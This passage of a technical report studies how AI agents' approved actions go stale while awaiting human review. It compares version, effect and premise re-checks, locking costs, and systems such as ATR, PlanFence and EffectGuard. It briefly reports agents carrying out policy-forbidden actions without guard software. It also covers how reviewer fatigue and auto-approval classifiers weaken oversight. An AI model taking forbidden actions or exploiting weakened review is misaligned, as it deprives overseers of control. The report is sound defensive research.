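The remaining six faulty cases had other problems, such as leaving an important operation unprotected. The researchers searched the code and its history for words like "lock" and "concurrency", then read the results by hand, so they may have missed both cases and faults. Ten framework-generated checks are also a small sample. Still, the difference between 11 out of 16 and none out of 10 is large, because the framework puts the version test into the update itself, while a programmer writing the check by hand has to remember to put the test and the update in one step.

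In one case, the developers of Discourse wanted to stop administrators from making conflicting decisions about a reported topic, so they put the version check and the update inside what looked like a single transaction. But the check used a different software library from the update, and the framework didn't include that library's queries in the transaction. Another administrator could therefore act between the check and the update.

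The faulty locks also failed in different ways. In the online shop software Spree, some code read a payment's status before locking the payment, so two identical checkout requests could both find it unprocessed and charge the customer twice. The slow Enactor at Amazon had much the same flaw. Wang and colleagues' remedy is to reread the data after taking the lock. Mastodon's locks were leases, and the code didn't check whether a lease had run out before the work was finished, so deleted posts could show up in followers' timelines.

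Some of these developers had good reasons not to use an ordinary database transaction. In ten of the 91 cases, the work spanned several web requests, as when a user opens a post, edits it for a while and then saves it. Keeping a transaction open throughout would slow down everyone else. An agent waiting for approval has the same problem, and Discourse's solution for edits would suit it too. The software keeps a record of what the user originally read. When the user saves, it takes a brief lock, checks the current post against that record, and writes only if nothing has changed.

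Even correct checks can miss changes that take another route. Spree had put its protection into the code that serves web pages, but the functions that did the same jobs for other programs had none. A customer's order could be safe through the website and still go wrong when a program placed one at the same time.

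## Choosing which conditions to re-check

The easiest condition to program for a conditional write is that nothing has changed. Terraform uses this condition for saved plans, so it rejects a plan if a colleague has made even an unrelated change. A narrower condition lets more good actions through but may miss a change that matters.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an £80 refund. An agent allowed to refund up to £100 sees that an order arrived with a defect and proposes refunding the customer. The refund depends on five premises: the customer received the order, it had a defect, nobody has refunded it yet, £80 is within the limit, and the agent has authority to issue refunds. Some of these may become false while the proposal waits for approval.

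### Three tests on one refund

A *version test* rejects the refund if any record the agent read has changed. An *effect test* simulates the action and compares the result with what the reviewer approved. A *premise test* checks whether the reasons for the refund still hold.

The first four changes below come from Lyu and colleagues. For the last one, suppose the refund goes to the customer's default account and the agent never looked up which account that is.

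| Change during the wait | Is the refund still right? | Version test | Effect test | Premise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes | Rejects | Passes | Passes |
| The limit falls to £90 | Yes | Rejects | Passes | Passes |
| The limit falls to £50 | No | Rejects | Passes | Rejects |
| A colleague issues the refund | No | Rejects | Passes | Rejects |
| The default account becomes a stranger's | No | Passes | Rejects | Passes |

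The version test wrongly rejects the refund after the first two changes, and misses the last change because the agent never read the account record. It can also miss a change to something the agent did read. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that orders from a vendor after checking its certificate. If the issuer revokes the certificate, the file stays the same, so comparing its contents still finds a match.

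If the rehearsal doesn't enforce the refund limit itself, the effect test wrongly passes the refund after the limit falls to £50, because the rehearsal still shows £80 going to the same customer. In a similar case from *Matoi* (Wang, 2026), a company cuts its ceiling to $40 after an agent has prepared a $73 refund. The refund would have the same effect as before, but the agent no longer has permission to make it. An effect test can also reject too much. If the refund shrinks to $50, the company may still allow it, but a test that requires an identical result will stop it.

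The premise test handles the first four changes correctly but misses the new account, because none of the five premises mentions it. A badly worded premise can also make the test reject too much. For example, if the limit falls from £100 to £90, "The limit is £100" becomes false, while "£80 is within the limit" stays true.

### Approving the effect instead of the request

Reviewers usually approve a request, such as "email the project list", but its effect depends on who is on the list when the agent sends the email. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper for ICML 2026, calls this problem stale consent. Its remedy, EffectGuard, rehearses the action and asks the reviewer to approve the effect, for example an email to five named people. Just before execution, it checks the effect again and lets the action run only if the effect still falls within the approved one. EffectGuard therefore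 stops the email if somebody has added a client to the list, but allows it if somebody has left.

In the experiment, language models made 1,377 valid proposals in four simulated settings. When the approval covered only the tool, the session or the request's arguments, 7.8% of the proposals (about 107) did more than the reviewer had approved. EffectGuard let none of these through and blocked no harmless actions. Snapshot locking, a stricter method, also stopped them all but blocked some harmless actions. Filling in the details before approval, such as replacing the list's name with the addresses on it, was possible in only 49% of cases and still failed where a default value or a reference could change later.

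The experiment counted effects that had grown beyond the approval, so the perfect score doesn't cover a refund whose limit has fallen. A smaller effect can also do harm, for example if the person who left the mailing list was the one who needed the email.

A rehearsal can also miss side effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that marks an invoice as paid in a database, which then automatically adds a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, makes the real changes inside a transaction, lists them before committing, and undoes everything if the list differs from what the reviewer approved. In tests on 206 public business tasks, it let every correct run through and stopped every incorrect one.

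EffectMatch won't start if the action could make lasting changes through a route it can't monitor or block. It can't undo a payment at another company, so in that case it can only stop the steps that follow. The result also depends on how detailed the comparison is. The coarsest setting compares only the type and number of changes to each table, so marking the wrong invoice as paid would count as a match.

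Zhang and colleagues' EffectMatch checks an action's effect and also ties each approval to a version of the task's data. Checking the effect alone would miss some changes. For example, if the company blocks the vendor after the approval, marking the invoice as paid still has the same effect. The version test catches this, but a harmless change to the data can also invalidate the approval.

### ATR's four outcomes

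Lyu and colleagues built a premise test called ATR. It stores what the agent read, the premises of its decision, the decision itself and the proposed action, with links between them. When a record changes, and again just before the action, ATR follows the links to the premises that depend on the changed record and tests only those. Developers write each premise as a small program, such as one that compares £80 with the current limit.

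| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The proposal stands | The limit falls to £90 |
| Refresh | ATR updates details that don't affect the decision, and the proposal stands | The customer's name changes |
| Replan | The agent has to reconsider the task | Somebody corrects the record to show that the product had no defect |
| Block | The action doesn't run | The limit falls to £50, or a colleague has already issued the refund |

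If several outcomes apply, ATR uses the one furthest down the table. ATR also blocks the action if it can't test a critical premise, for example because a service is down.

Lyu and colleagues prove that an action with a false critical premise can't go through ATR, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. Every record that could affect the action has a stored link to it.
2. Each program that tests a premise gives the right answer.
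3. Any change that could make a premise false also changes the record's version.
4. The version that ATR sends to the target belongs to the values it has just tested.
5. The target carries out the action only if all the versions sent still match, with the comparison and the action in one step.

The proof covers only premises whose versions the target can check. The revoked certificate would violate the third assumption. Under the fourth assumption, ATR can safely send a newer version number than the one the agent first read, because ATR has tested the premises against that newer version.

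The main experiment used three scenarios: the refund, the repair of a cloud service and a purchase. Each had five possible changes, making 15 cases. Lyu and colleagues ran each case 14,000 times, for 210,000 runs in total.

| Method | Invalid actions released (out of 126,000) | Harmless changes that forced a new plan (out of 84,000) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 126,000 | 0 |
| Version test | 0 | 84,000 |
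| Test of every premise | 0 | 0 |
| ATR | 0 | 0 |

The developers wrote the premises and judged the answers by the same rules that ATR uses. ATR's perfect score therefore shows that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are complete or that a language model could write them. The developers also chose the 60% share of harmful changes, so it doesn't measure how often real changes are harmful.

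ATR was faster than testing every premise, with a median of 11 microseconds against 40. With 4,093 recorded reads, ATR took 9 microseconds and the full test took 2.6 milliseconds. Neither delay matters much for an agent that reasons for seconds or minutes. The difference could matter if each test had to call a remote service, but the timings didn't include such calls. Wang found that a related method, reusing parts of an earlier analysis, cut total costs by only 3.5% in one programming language and 1.8% in another. Choosing conditions carefully therefore seems more useful for avoiding needless rejections than for saving computing time.

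### Two doctors go off call

It may seem enough to test the record that an action is about to change. Ports and Grittner (2012), in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, show why it isn't. Alice and Bob are the only doctors on call, and at least one of them has to stay. Both ask to go off call at the same moment:

| Step | Alice's transaction | Bob's transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts two doctors on call | Counts two doctors on call |
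| 2 | Takes Alice off call | Takes Bob off call |
| 3 | Commits | Commits |

Suppose Alice and Bob are the only doctors on call, and two transactions run at the same time. Each counts two doctors on call, then one transaction takes Alice off call and the other takes Bob off. Nobody is on call afterwards. If the transactions had run one after the other, the second would have counted only one doctor and stopped. Checking the version of the record being changed doesn't prevent this, because each transaction changes a different record.

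This fault, called *write skew*, can happen when two transactions read the same data and then change different parts of it, as with the volume and its only backup. Testing the whole read set prevents it.

Checking a condition can still fail here if the check runs separately from the change. If Alice's and Bob's transactions both check that another doctor is on call before either commits, both checks pass. Putting the check into the update command may not be enough, because many databases use *snapshot isolation*, in which each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began and fails only if another transaction has changed the records it is changing. Both commands would then read that two doctors are on call, and both updates would succeed.

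Amazon's cloud database Aurora DSQL supports only snapshot isolation. In *Aurora DSQL*, Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues (2026) defend this choice by arguing that transactions read far more than they write, so rejecting them for outdated reads would cause many more failures. They also report that few customers of Amazon's older Aurora databases choose full protection for production use. Ports and Grittner, who added full protection to PostgreSQL, measured performance less than 7% below that of snapshot isolation. They argue that finding every possible case of write skew by hand is too difficult for many users.

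An agent's developer therefore shouldn't assume that the database checks everything a transaction read. One workaround is to make both transactions update a shared record, such as tonight's rota, so that they conflict even though they change different doctors' records.

### Finding out what an agent read

Testing the read set requires a list of what the agent read. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) compiles this list automatically with a program that sits between the agents and their shared data. The program logs every record an agent fetches, along with its version. When the agent saves something, the program rejects the save if any other record the agent fetched has since changed.

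Khan tried this with groups of four agents designing data pipelines. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves went through even though the agent had read something that was now out of date. With the check on, this happened in none of 638 saves. Khan did not measure whether these saves led to worse designs.

On a set of coding tasks, however, S-Bus did not detect most of the agents' reads. Of 128,622 references to shared records, 73.9% had no matching fetch in the same step, with the share ranging from 51% to 84% by task. The agents were working from earlier parts of their conversations, which S-Bus can't observe. In another workload the share was only 7.4%, because those agents fetched every record at every step.

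The 74% figure therefore depends heavily on how the agents work and how long S-Bus keeps its log. When S-Bus kept the log for a whole session, it covered 99.8% of the references. But a longer log contains more records that no longer matter, and a change to any of them can cause a rejection.

The references are also only a rough guide to what the agents relied on. Khan counted exact mentions of a record's name, which misses paraphrases and includes passing remarks. Asking agents which records they used isn't reliable either, since a human annotator judged 49% of the entries in their lists wrong.

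Updating S-Bus's log also doesn't repair an outdated decision. Khan tested an add-on that detected references to unfetched records, fetched their latest versions and added them to the log, but did not prompt the model to reconsider its decision. The results were as bad as with no check, because the agent's work was still based on the old versions.

### Plans handed from one agent to another

The same problem arises when one agent makes a plan and another carries it out. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of a planner that reads version 3 of a customer's requirement and stores a plan to ship the order. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. A second agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirement, but it follows the plan and ships the order.

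Their system, PlanFence, stores links from each plan to the exact records behind it. For a record *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the version that the plan used, *C*(*x*) the version that the acting agent holds, and *H*(*x*) the current version according to the record's owner. PlanFence lets the action run only if

*F*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) = *H*(*x*)

for every record that the developer has declared relevant. In the shipping example, *F* is 3 while *C* and *H* are 4. An ordinary freshness check compares only *C* with *H*, and finds nothing wrong. PlanFence requests a new plan based on version 4. If the new plan fails the check too, it blocks the action.

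Chen and colleagues first tested S-Bus's checker on 30 such handovers. It missed all 30 conflicts because its log showed that the second agent had read the current requirement. When they supplied the versions the plan was based on, the same checker caught all 30. PlanFence, which finds those versions by following the plan's links, caught 29, and the remaining trial timed out during startup.

In a test of 30 live tasks with five agents each, a requirement was changed after the planning. The agents completed all 30 tasks correctly with PlanFence, but acted on the old plan every time with only a freshness check. That comparison is somewhat unfair to freshness checks, because this one ran after the agent had chosen its action. In a further test, the agent updated its information before choosing an action and chose the right one in 28 of 30 tasks. It still completed none, because another agent,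 acting as auditor, had the old requirement and undid the correct action.

PlanFence checks whether any record on a short list has changed version, so even correcting a spelling mistake in the requirement would trigger a new plan. If the listed records change often, the agent may never get to act. In one simulation where replanning took two seconds, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions when the relevant records changed twice a second. When unrelated records changed at the same rate, all 30 went ahead.

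On a simulated mobile network, the check delayed each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds, regardless of how often records changed. Announcing every change to every agent took 52 milliseconds per action when changes were rare, but 1,196 when they were frequent. Chen and colleagues recommend announcements when there is no more than about one change per action, and PlanFence when there are more.

### Premises that nobody wrote down

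A premise test can't detect a change in something that nobody listed. Lyu and colleagues measured the effect by deleting the link between a critical record and the decision in some of ATR's runs. They tried 35,000 harmful changes at each rate of deletion:

| Share of runs with the link missing | Harmful actions released |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% |
| 5% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 9.97% |

Almost every missing link let a harmful action through, because nothing else in ATR covered for it.

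Language models can suggest the links, but they miss some. Khan had separate models read the agents' output and list the records that each agent had used. Depending on the model, they found 59% to 77% of the records that the agents had reported. The agents over-reported, so some of the missing records may not have mattered. Still, if a developer relied on such a list, ATR would overlook changes to any record left off it.

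Rules written in advance leave gaps too. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) turned the written policies for simulated customer-service tasks into 45 rules, which its software tests against fresh data before each action. The agents carried out at least 33 actions that the rules forbid without the software, and none with it. But the rules covered only the parts of the policies that software could enforce. A language model that judged the conversations against the full policies flagged 9.7% of them without the software and 5.6% with it. The model makes mistakes, so the 5.6% is only a rough indication of how much the rules left out.

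When it is unclear which inputs mattered, Lyu and colleagues suggest linking all of them to the decision. If one of them changes and no premise covers the change, ATR asks for a new plan or blocks the action. In effect, ATR then applies a premise test to whatever the developers anticipated and a version test to everything else the agent read. This causes some unnecessary replanning, but it is safer than ignoring the change. (Another possibility is to let the agent judge whether an unexpected change matters, which a later section covers.)

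Even this doesn't help with facts the agent never read. Suppose the customer phones during the wait to ask for a replacement instead of a refund, and the call centre notes this in its own system. The five premises still hold, the records the agent read haven't changed, and the refund would still pay £80 to the right account, so all three tests pass and the customer gets a refund they no longer want.

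### Premises held in other systems

Some premises are known but stored where the target can't test them. For example, the refund limit may be in a policy service, while the order and the refund are in a shop's database. ATR can query the policy service for the current limit, but the limit may fall before the shop's database records the refund. A conditional write on the order won't detect this, because a change to the limit doesn't change the order's version.

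Lyu and colleagues staged this sequence 100 times. When the database checked only the order's version, it accepted the refund every time, although the new limit no longer allowed it. When the database also checked the policy's version in the same step, it rejected the refund every time. The test repeated one sequence under controlled conditions, so it shows that the fault can happen and that checking both versions can prevent it, but not how often the fault happens in practice.

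The database can check the policy's version only if it has access to the policy. The simplest arrangement is to keep the policy and the orders in the same database. If the shop's database holds only a copy of the policy, that copy may be out of date. When the condition is a budget, the agent can reserve £80 before issuing the refund, so that nobody else can spend the money first.

An agent should also re-check authority, because a manager may withdraw an approval just before the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that the evidence of authority must still be fresh when the action takes effect, and must apply to that same action. Sankar and colleagues' software ties a customer's confirmation to one exact proposal and one version of the data, and accepts it only once. An agent therefore can't reuse a confirmation for a different refund, or for the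 same refund after the data has changed.

He and Yu go further and hold all of these conditions fixed until the database has safely stored the change. Their system offers two levels of strictness. The stricter one requires every value that the agent used to be unchanged, much like a version test. Under the other, values can change, but the system must approve the action again against the current ones, much like a premise test. Their prototype prevented every fault in 28 test sequences and added an average of 3.2 milliseconds to each commit. But it can protect an outside condition only if the system that holds it keeps it fixed or issues a permit that stays valid until the commit.

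When no such arrangement exists, Lyu and colleagues recommend blocking any irreversible action. Applied strictly, this advice would block most automated emails, because an ordinary mail server can't check a customer's order or a company's policy before delivering a message.

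## A cost model for waiting and repeated work

A lock makes other people wait, and a failed re-check makes the agent and its reviewer repeat their work. A short calculation can show which loss is greater. The model below is original to this report, and its inputs are illustrative.

Suppose changes that would break a premise arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, and the gap lasts *T* hours. The chance that none arrives during the gap is e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>, so the approval is stale at the end of it with probability

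1 − e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>.

With a re-check, the agent starts again after each failure. If every attempt has the same chance of success, it needs e<sup>λ*T*</sup> attempts on average, and all but the last of them fail. Each failure costs *R* hours of new planning and *H* hours of new human review, so the expected cost of re-checking is

(e<sup>λ*T*</sup> − 1)(*R* + *H*).

With a lock, the action succeeds the first time, but on average λ*T* changes arrive during the gap and must wait until it ends. Waits range from *T* hours for a change that arrives at the start to almost nothing for one that arrives at the end, so the average wait is *T*/2 and the total is λ*T*²/2. A lock may also block harmless changes, such as a new label on the storage volume. If it blocks *k* − 1 harmless changes for each harmful one, the total rises to *k*λ*T*²/2.

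The volume example had a gap of four hours. The table uses that gap, with *k* = 1, for a slow and a fast rate of change:

| | λ = 0.05 (one change in 20 hours) | λ = 0.5 (one change in 2 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that go stale | 18% | 86% |
| Attempts needed with re-checking | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Repeated work if *R* + *H* is 15 minutes | 0.06 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Repeated work if all four hours are redone | 0.9 hours | 26 hours |
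| Other people's waiting with a lock | 0.4 hours | 4 hours |

Re-checking is much cheaper at both rates if the proposal spent most of the four hours in a queue, but the lock is cheaper at both if the agent was working the whole time. At the faster rate, 7.4 attempts of four hours each also take about 30 hours from start to finish, even if people and machines are busy for only a small part of that time.

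*AgenticFlict* (2026) found that 27.67% of coding agents' pull requests ran into merge conflicts. If the same share of approvals were stale, λ*T* would be about 0.32, between the table's two columns but closer to the slow one. The conflict rate is a crude proxy, since a merge conflict only shows that two changes clash in the text of the code.

### Why the rate of change often cancels out

When λ*T* is small, e<sup>λ*T*</sup> − 1 is roughly λ*T*. Re-checking then costs about λ*T*(*R* + *H*), and locking costs λ*T* times *kT*/2. The rate of change appears in both, so the choice comes down to comparing

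*R* + *H* with *kT*/2.

Each conflict leads to one repeat of the work under re-checking, or to a wait of half the gap for each of *k* people under locking. With a four-hour gap and *k* = 1, re-checking loses less time if a repeat takes less than about two hours. Teams can usually make this comparison because they have a fair idea of how long their work takes, and they don't need to know how often its premises stop being true, which is usually much harder for them to estimate.

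The shortcut is inaccurate when changes are frequent. The exact threshold for *R* + *H* is *kT*/2 multiplied by λ*T*/(e<sup>λ*T*</sup> − 1). With one change every 20 hours, the threshold is 1.8 hours, close to the shortcut's estimate of two hours. With one change every two hours, it is only 38 minutes, because a single action fails several times.

A high *k* favours re-checking only if the re-check distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. A version test doesn't, so it fails *k* times as often. For small rates, the comparison is then between *R* + *H* and *T*/2, regardless of *k*. A team that replaces a coarse lock with an equally coarse version test may gain nothing.

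The hours also need to be weighted by what they cost. Say a repeat takes 20 minutes of an agent's time at $6 an hour and five minutes of a reviewer's at $60, or $7 in all. If the lock leaves an engineer with nothing to do for two hours at $60 an hour, it costs $120, and re-checking is far cheaper. If the engineer can do other work meanwhile and the delay costs only $3 an hour, the lock costs $6, slightly less than the repeat. The total should also include the cost of acting late. Keeping an unused volume for another day costs little, but losing four hours at each attempt is too long for an agent repairing a failed payment system.

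### Uneven waits, bursts and queues

The formulas assume a fixed gap, but real waits vary widely. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, found that accepted fixes took a median of 1.2 hours to merge, with the middle half taking from 0.1 to 16 hours. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of merged agent pull requests took six minutes or less to merge, while those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Many of the fast ones probably had no human review.

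Suppose half of all approvals take 6 minutes and half take 7.9 hours, which keeps the average at four hours. With one change every two hours, a lock delays others by 7.8 hours instead of 4, because the delay rises with the square of the gap. The effect on re-checking depends on why some approvals are slow. If each new attempt has an even chance of getting a fast reviewer, an action needs only about 2 attempts. But if the same half of the proposals is slow every time, perhaps because only one busy person can approve them, the average rises to 26 attempts.

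Changes also come in bursts. If ten changes occur within one hour, once every 20 hours, the average is still one change every two hours, but a four-hour gap overlaps a burst only about a quarter of the time. Re-checking then fails far less often than the 86% in the table, though a retry that starts during a burst is likely to fail again.

Coding agents contribute to such bursts. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu and Karthik (2026) found that 40.2% of the repositories they examined had agent pull requests open at the same time, and that pull requests from these overlapping pairs made up 79.4% of all agent pull requests. One agent's successful change can therefore make another's approval stale, so λ rises with the number of agents at work.

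Queues are the biggest problem for the model, because each failed re-check sends another proposal to the reviewer. If a reviewer can handle 12 proposals an hour and receives 10 new ones, and arrivals and reviewing times vary at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average delay of 1/(12 − 10) hours, or 30 minutes. At λ = 0.05, repeats lengthen this to about 35 minutes. At λ = 0.5, each action needs about 1.28 reviews even with a 30-minute gap, so the reviewer would need to handle 12.8 an hour, which is more than they can. The queue would keep growing, and the longer waits would make more approvals stale.

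The waits are getting longer. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to 2–3 hours by early 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company whose AI tools produced more code than its staff could review. Among changes that got a substantive human review, the slowest tenth took 114 hours or more at the peak. Overall times later improved, mainly because the share of merged changes that got such a review fell from about 48% to 21%.

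The formula for locks leaves out deadlock and the delays that a waiting agent causes for other agents. In a busy system, a waiting agent often holds locks of its own, so delays spread from one agent to the next.

### When computing power is scarce

Database researchers spent years comparing locks with re-checks in simulations and got contradictory results. Agrawal, Carey and Livny (1987) showed in *Concurrency Control Performance Modeling* that much of the disagreement came from assumptions about computing resources. Some studies had assumed unlimited processors and disks, so restarting a transaction took no resources from other transactions. In studies that assumed limited resources, every restart used time that another transaction needed.

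They ran both methods in the same simulator and varied the hardware. One "resource unit" was a processor and two disks. Locking completed the most transactions per second with 1, 5 and 10 units, but with 25 the optimistic method, which re-checks at the end, was slightly ahead. At its best with 25 units, the optimistic method kept the disks busy 81% of the time, but they did useful work only 30% of the time. Locking kept them busy 34% of the time, and they also did useful work 30% of the time. The optimistic method could waste more than half of its disk work without falling behind because the disks would otherwise have been idle.

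When hardware was plentiful, locking had a different problem. As more transactions ran at once, more of them waited for each other's locks, until adding another transaction reduced total throughput. The simple formula leaves out this spreading delay.

One of their experiments resembles an agent waiting for approval. Each transaction read some data, paused while a user looked at the screen, and then wrote its changes. It needed about half a second of processor and disk time. Locking performed better with a pause of one second, but the optimistic method performed better with pauses of 5 or 10 seconds, even with only one resource unit. The long pauses left enough idle hardware to repeat work with little delay, while locks held through the pauses blocked other users.

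The hours a proposal spends in a reviewer's queue are like those pauses, and favour re-checking for the same reason. The agent's own reasoning is different because it uses expensive computing power. The reviewer's time may be the scarcest resource. A company can rent more processors in minutes, but if one overworked person has to approve every new plan, repeating work uses up that person's limited time, however much computing power is available.

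The model above assumes that a retry is no more likely to fail than a fresh attempt. Agrawal and colleagues also tested this assumption. Many earlier studies had replaced each restarted transaction with an unrelated new one to simplify the mathematics. When the simulator reran the same transaction, it often conflicted over the same data again, and throughput fell. The effect was large for methods that rely on restarts and smaller for locking, but it didn't change which method performed best. An estimate of e<sup>λ*T*</sup> attempts is therefore likely to be too low when several agents try to use the same record.

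### Why long jobs suffer most

Making a job ten times as long increases the work wasted by re-checking much more than tenfold. With one change every 20 hours, a four-hour job needs 1.2 attempts and a 40-hour job needs 7.4. If the agent has to redo everything, the longer job wastes about 256 hours on average, compared with 0.9 for the shorter one. Locking makes others wait 40 hours for the longer job, compared with 0.4 for the shorter one. The waste from re-checking therefore grows almost 300-fold, compared with a 100-fold increase in waiting.

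Longer jobs also tend to read more records, which raises λ. If doubling a job's length also doubles the number of records it relies on, λ*T* quadruples, and the share of stale approvals rises from 18% to 55%. Larger pull requests in *AgenticFlict* are more likely to have merge conflicts, which fits this pattern.

Short jobs add to the repeated work on long ones. While one agent works on a two-day job, others can finish dozens of short jobs, any of which may invalidate it. Kung and Robinson guarded against this problem, known as starvation. It is easy to overlook because the system as a whole still finishes many jobs.

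Much depends on how much of each round is work rather than waiting. If a proposal takes 15 minutes to prepare and review but waits 40 hours for an answer, the repeats add only 1.6 hours of work, while a lock would still hold others up for 40 hours. But the action would be very late, because 7.4 rounds take about 12 days. Telling the agent as soon as a premise breaks, instead of at the end of each round, would cut this to just over 5 days.

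In a queue, a long job delays the jobs behind it. Uber's SubmitQueue builds and tests code changes before they join the main code. According to Uber's *Bypassing Large Diffs in SubmitQueue*, large changes held up the ones behind them, so the company at first required developers to submit them outside US business hours. Faster builds made the rule unnecessary for a while. But within two years, the largest change each month affected 2.5 times as many parts of the code, the rate of changes more than doubled, and the delays returned.

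### How fast approvals expire

The model treats λ as a measurable constant. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often approvals go stale in five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running: a sensor network, a cloud-computing simulator, an online marketplace that repairs its own faults, an image-recognition service and a job dispatcher. In each, a controller proposes an action and a checker approves or rejects it while the system keeps changing.

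The researchers recorded each system's behaviour, then applied the same test to the same proposed action a few simulator steps later. After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases for the job dispatcher and 48.4% for the sensor network. These figures include rejected actions that had become acceptable. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer correct. Steps differ in length between systems, so the figures can't be converted to hourly rates and compared.

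The results don't fit a constant rate of permanent changes well. In the marketplace, 16.5% of verdicts had changed after one step. If each later step had permanently changed 16.5% of the remaining verdicts, 76% would have changed after eight steps, but 32.7% had. In the sensor network and the cloud simulator, the share of changed verdicts was already near 48% after one step and barely moved after that. One likely explanation is that the tested value kept crossing its limit in both directions. If so, faster approval would help little, but a test at the moment of acting would still work, and an action that failed the test might become acceptable again without a new plan.

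Their remedy gives each approval its own expiry time, based on how far the system is from its limit and how fast it has been moving:

*valid steps = margin / recent volatility*

The sensor network must keep its packet loss, the share of messages that go missing, at or below 0.10. Suppose packet loss is now 0.06, which leaves a margin of 0.04, and its recent volatility is about 0.005 per step. The approval then lasts 0.04/0.005 = 8 steps. If the action comes later, the system uses a fallback instead. The volatility is a running average of movement per step that gives the latest movement a weight of 10%. Approvals also have a maximum duration.

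After eight steps, this cut the share of expired approvals to 0% in three of the systems, 0.6% in the job dispatcher and 1.8% in the marketplace. It can't guarantee that an approval is still good, because it assumes the near future will resemble the recent past. If a radio link fails and packet loss jumps from 0.06 to 0.15 in one step, the approval expires at once, however stable the network was before. The method also requires a condition that compares a number with a limit. It might suit "this account holds enough money for the payment", but "no machine is using this volume" has no margin or volatility to measure.

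A method could also reach 0% by blocking nearly everything. Shraga and colleagues report what blocking cost only for the sensor network, as an average reward in which numbers closer to zero are better:

| Rule for using an approval | Expired approvals used | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always use it | 24.0% | −960 |
| Margin divided by volatility | 0% | −960 |
| Margin alone | 0% | −1,050 |
| Volatility alone | 23.9% | −965 |
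| Same time limit for every approval | Not reported | −1,200 |

The combined rule lost no reward, while the fixed time limit did worst, which is a reason to be wary of making all approvals lapse after a set time, such as an hour. However, always using the approval scored just as well as the combined rule, even though 24% of those approvals had expired. Either the expired approvals did little harm or the reward didn't measure the harm they did.

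These experiments used a fixed rule as the approver so that mistakes in the original approval wouldn't affect the results. In a separate test on the sensor network, four language models acted as approvers, and 11.5% to 36.8% of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later. Some of those actions had been unacceptable from the start.

### What it costs to ask a person again

*H* is small when measured only in time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 agent requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, the median decision took 16 seconds, and people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, the median rose to 39 seconds and people approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests.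 When the prompt organised the same facts around the action's consequences, the median was 33 seconds and the approval rate for unsafe requests was 24.2%, though the drop from 32.5% could be due to chance.

Even 39 seconds is trivial next to a four-hour gap. The larger problem is that people pay less attention the more often they have to answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission prompt in each coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

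If conditions change once every two hours, the model's agent needs 7.4 approvals for each completed action, so its reviewer would have handled more than 50 requests by the seventh action. Re-checking would still catch the broken premises, but by then the reviewer would be a poor safeguard against bad plans. The exact percentages may not carry over to other workplaces, because the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects and Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative. Those reasons do less to explain the decline during a session.

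Developers describe the same thing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. So if a person has approved six earlier versions of a plan, the software shouldn't act as if they would approve the seventh.

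Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to run individual commands. This suggests that users give more thought to one question about a revised plan than to a string of questions about its steps, although plans may also contain more to object to.

Some people stop answering questions altogether when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users had done so to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *H* is then zero, but human review no longer provides any protection. Experienced users may make up for some of that lost protection by watching the agent as it works. Anthropic found that they interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

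An organisation can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and occasionally inserting a flawed but harmless proposal to see whether anyone notices.

Interrupting a person also has a cost separate from the time spent answering. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, with separate costs for sending a question, answering it and waiting. An agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first, which saves the cost of answering but not of the interruption. Withdrawing stale proposals would help in the same way. If the storage volume is attached at noon, the software can remove the proposed deletion from the reviewer's queue straight away, so that nobody spends time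 at 13:50 on a proposal that will fail its re-check at 14:00.

A program can also review actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether each action may run. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and this rate did not fall in longer sessions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it also re-checks one premise, the current state of the code. Automated review makes *H* almost zero, which favours re-checking over locks. But the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

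## Measured costs of locking and re-checking for AI agents

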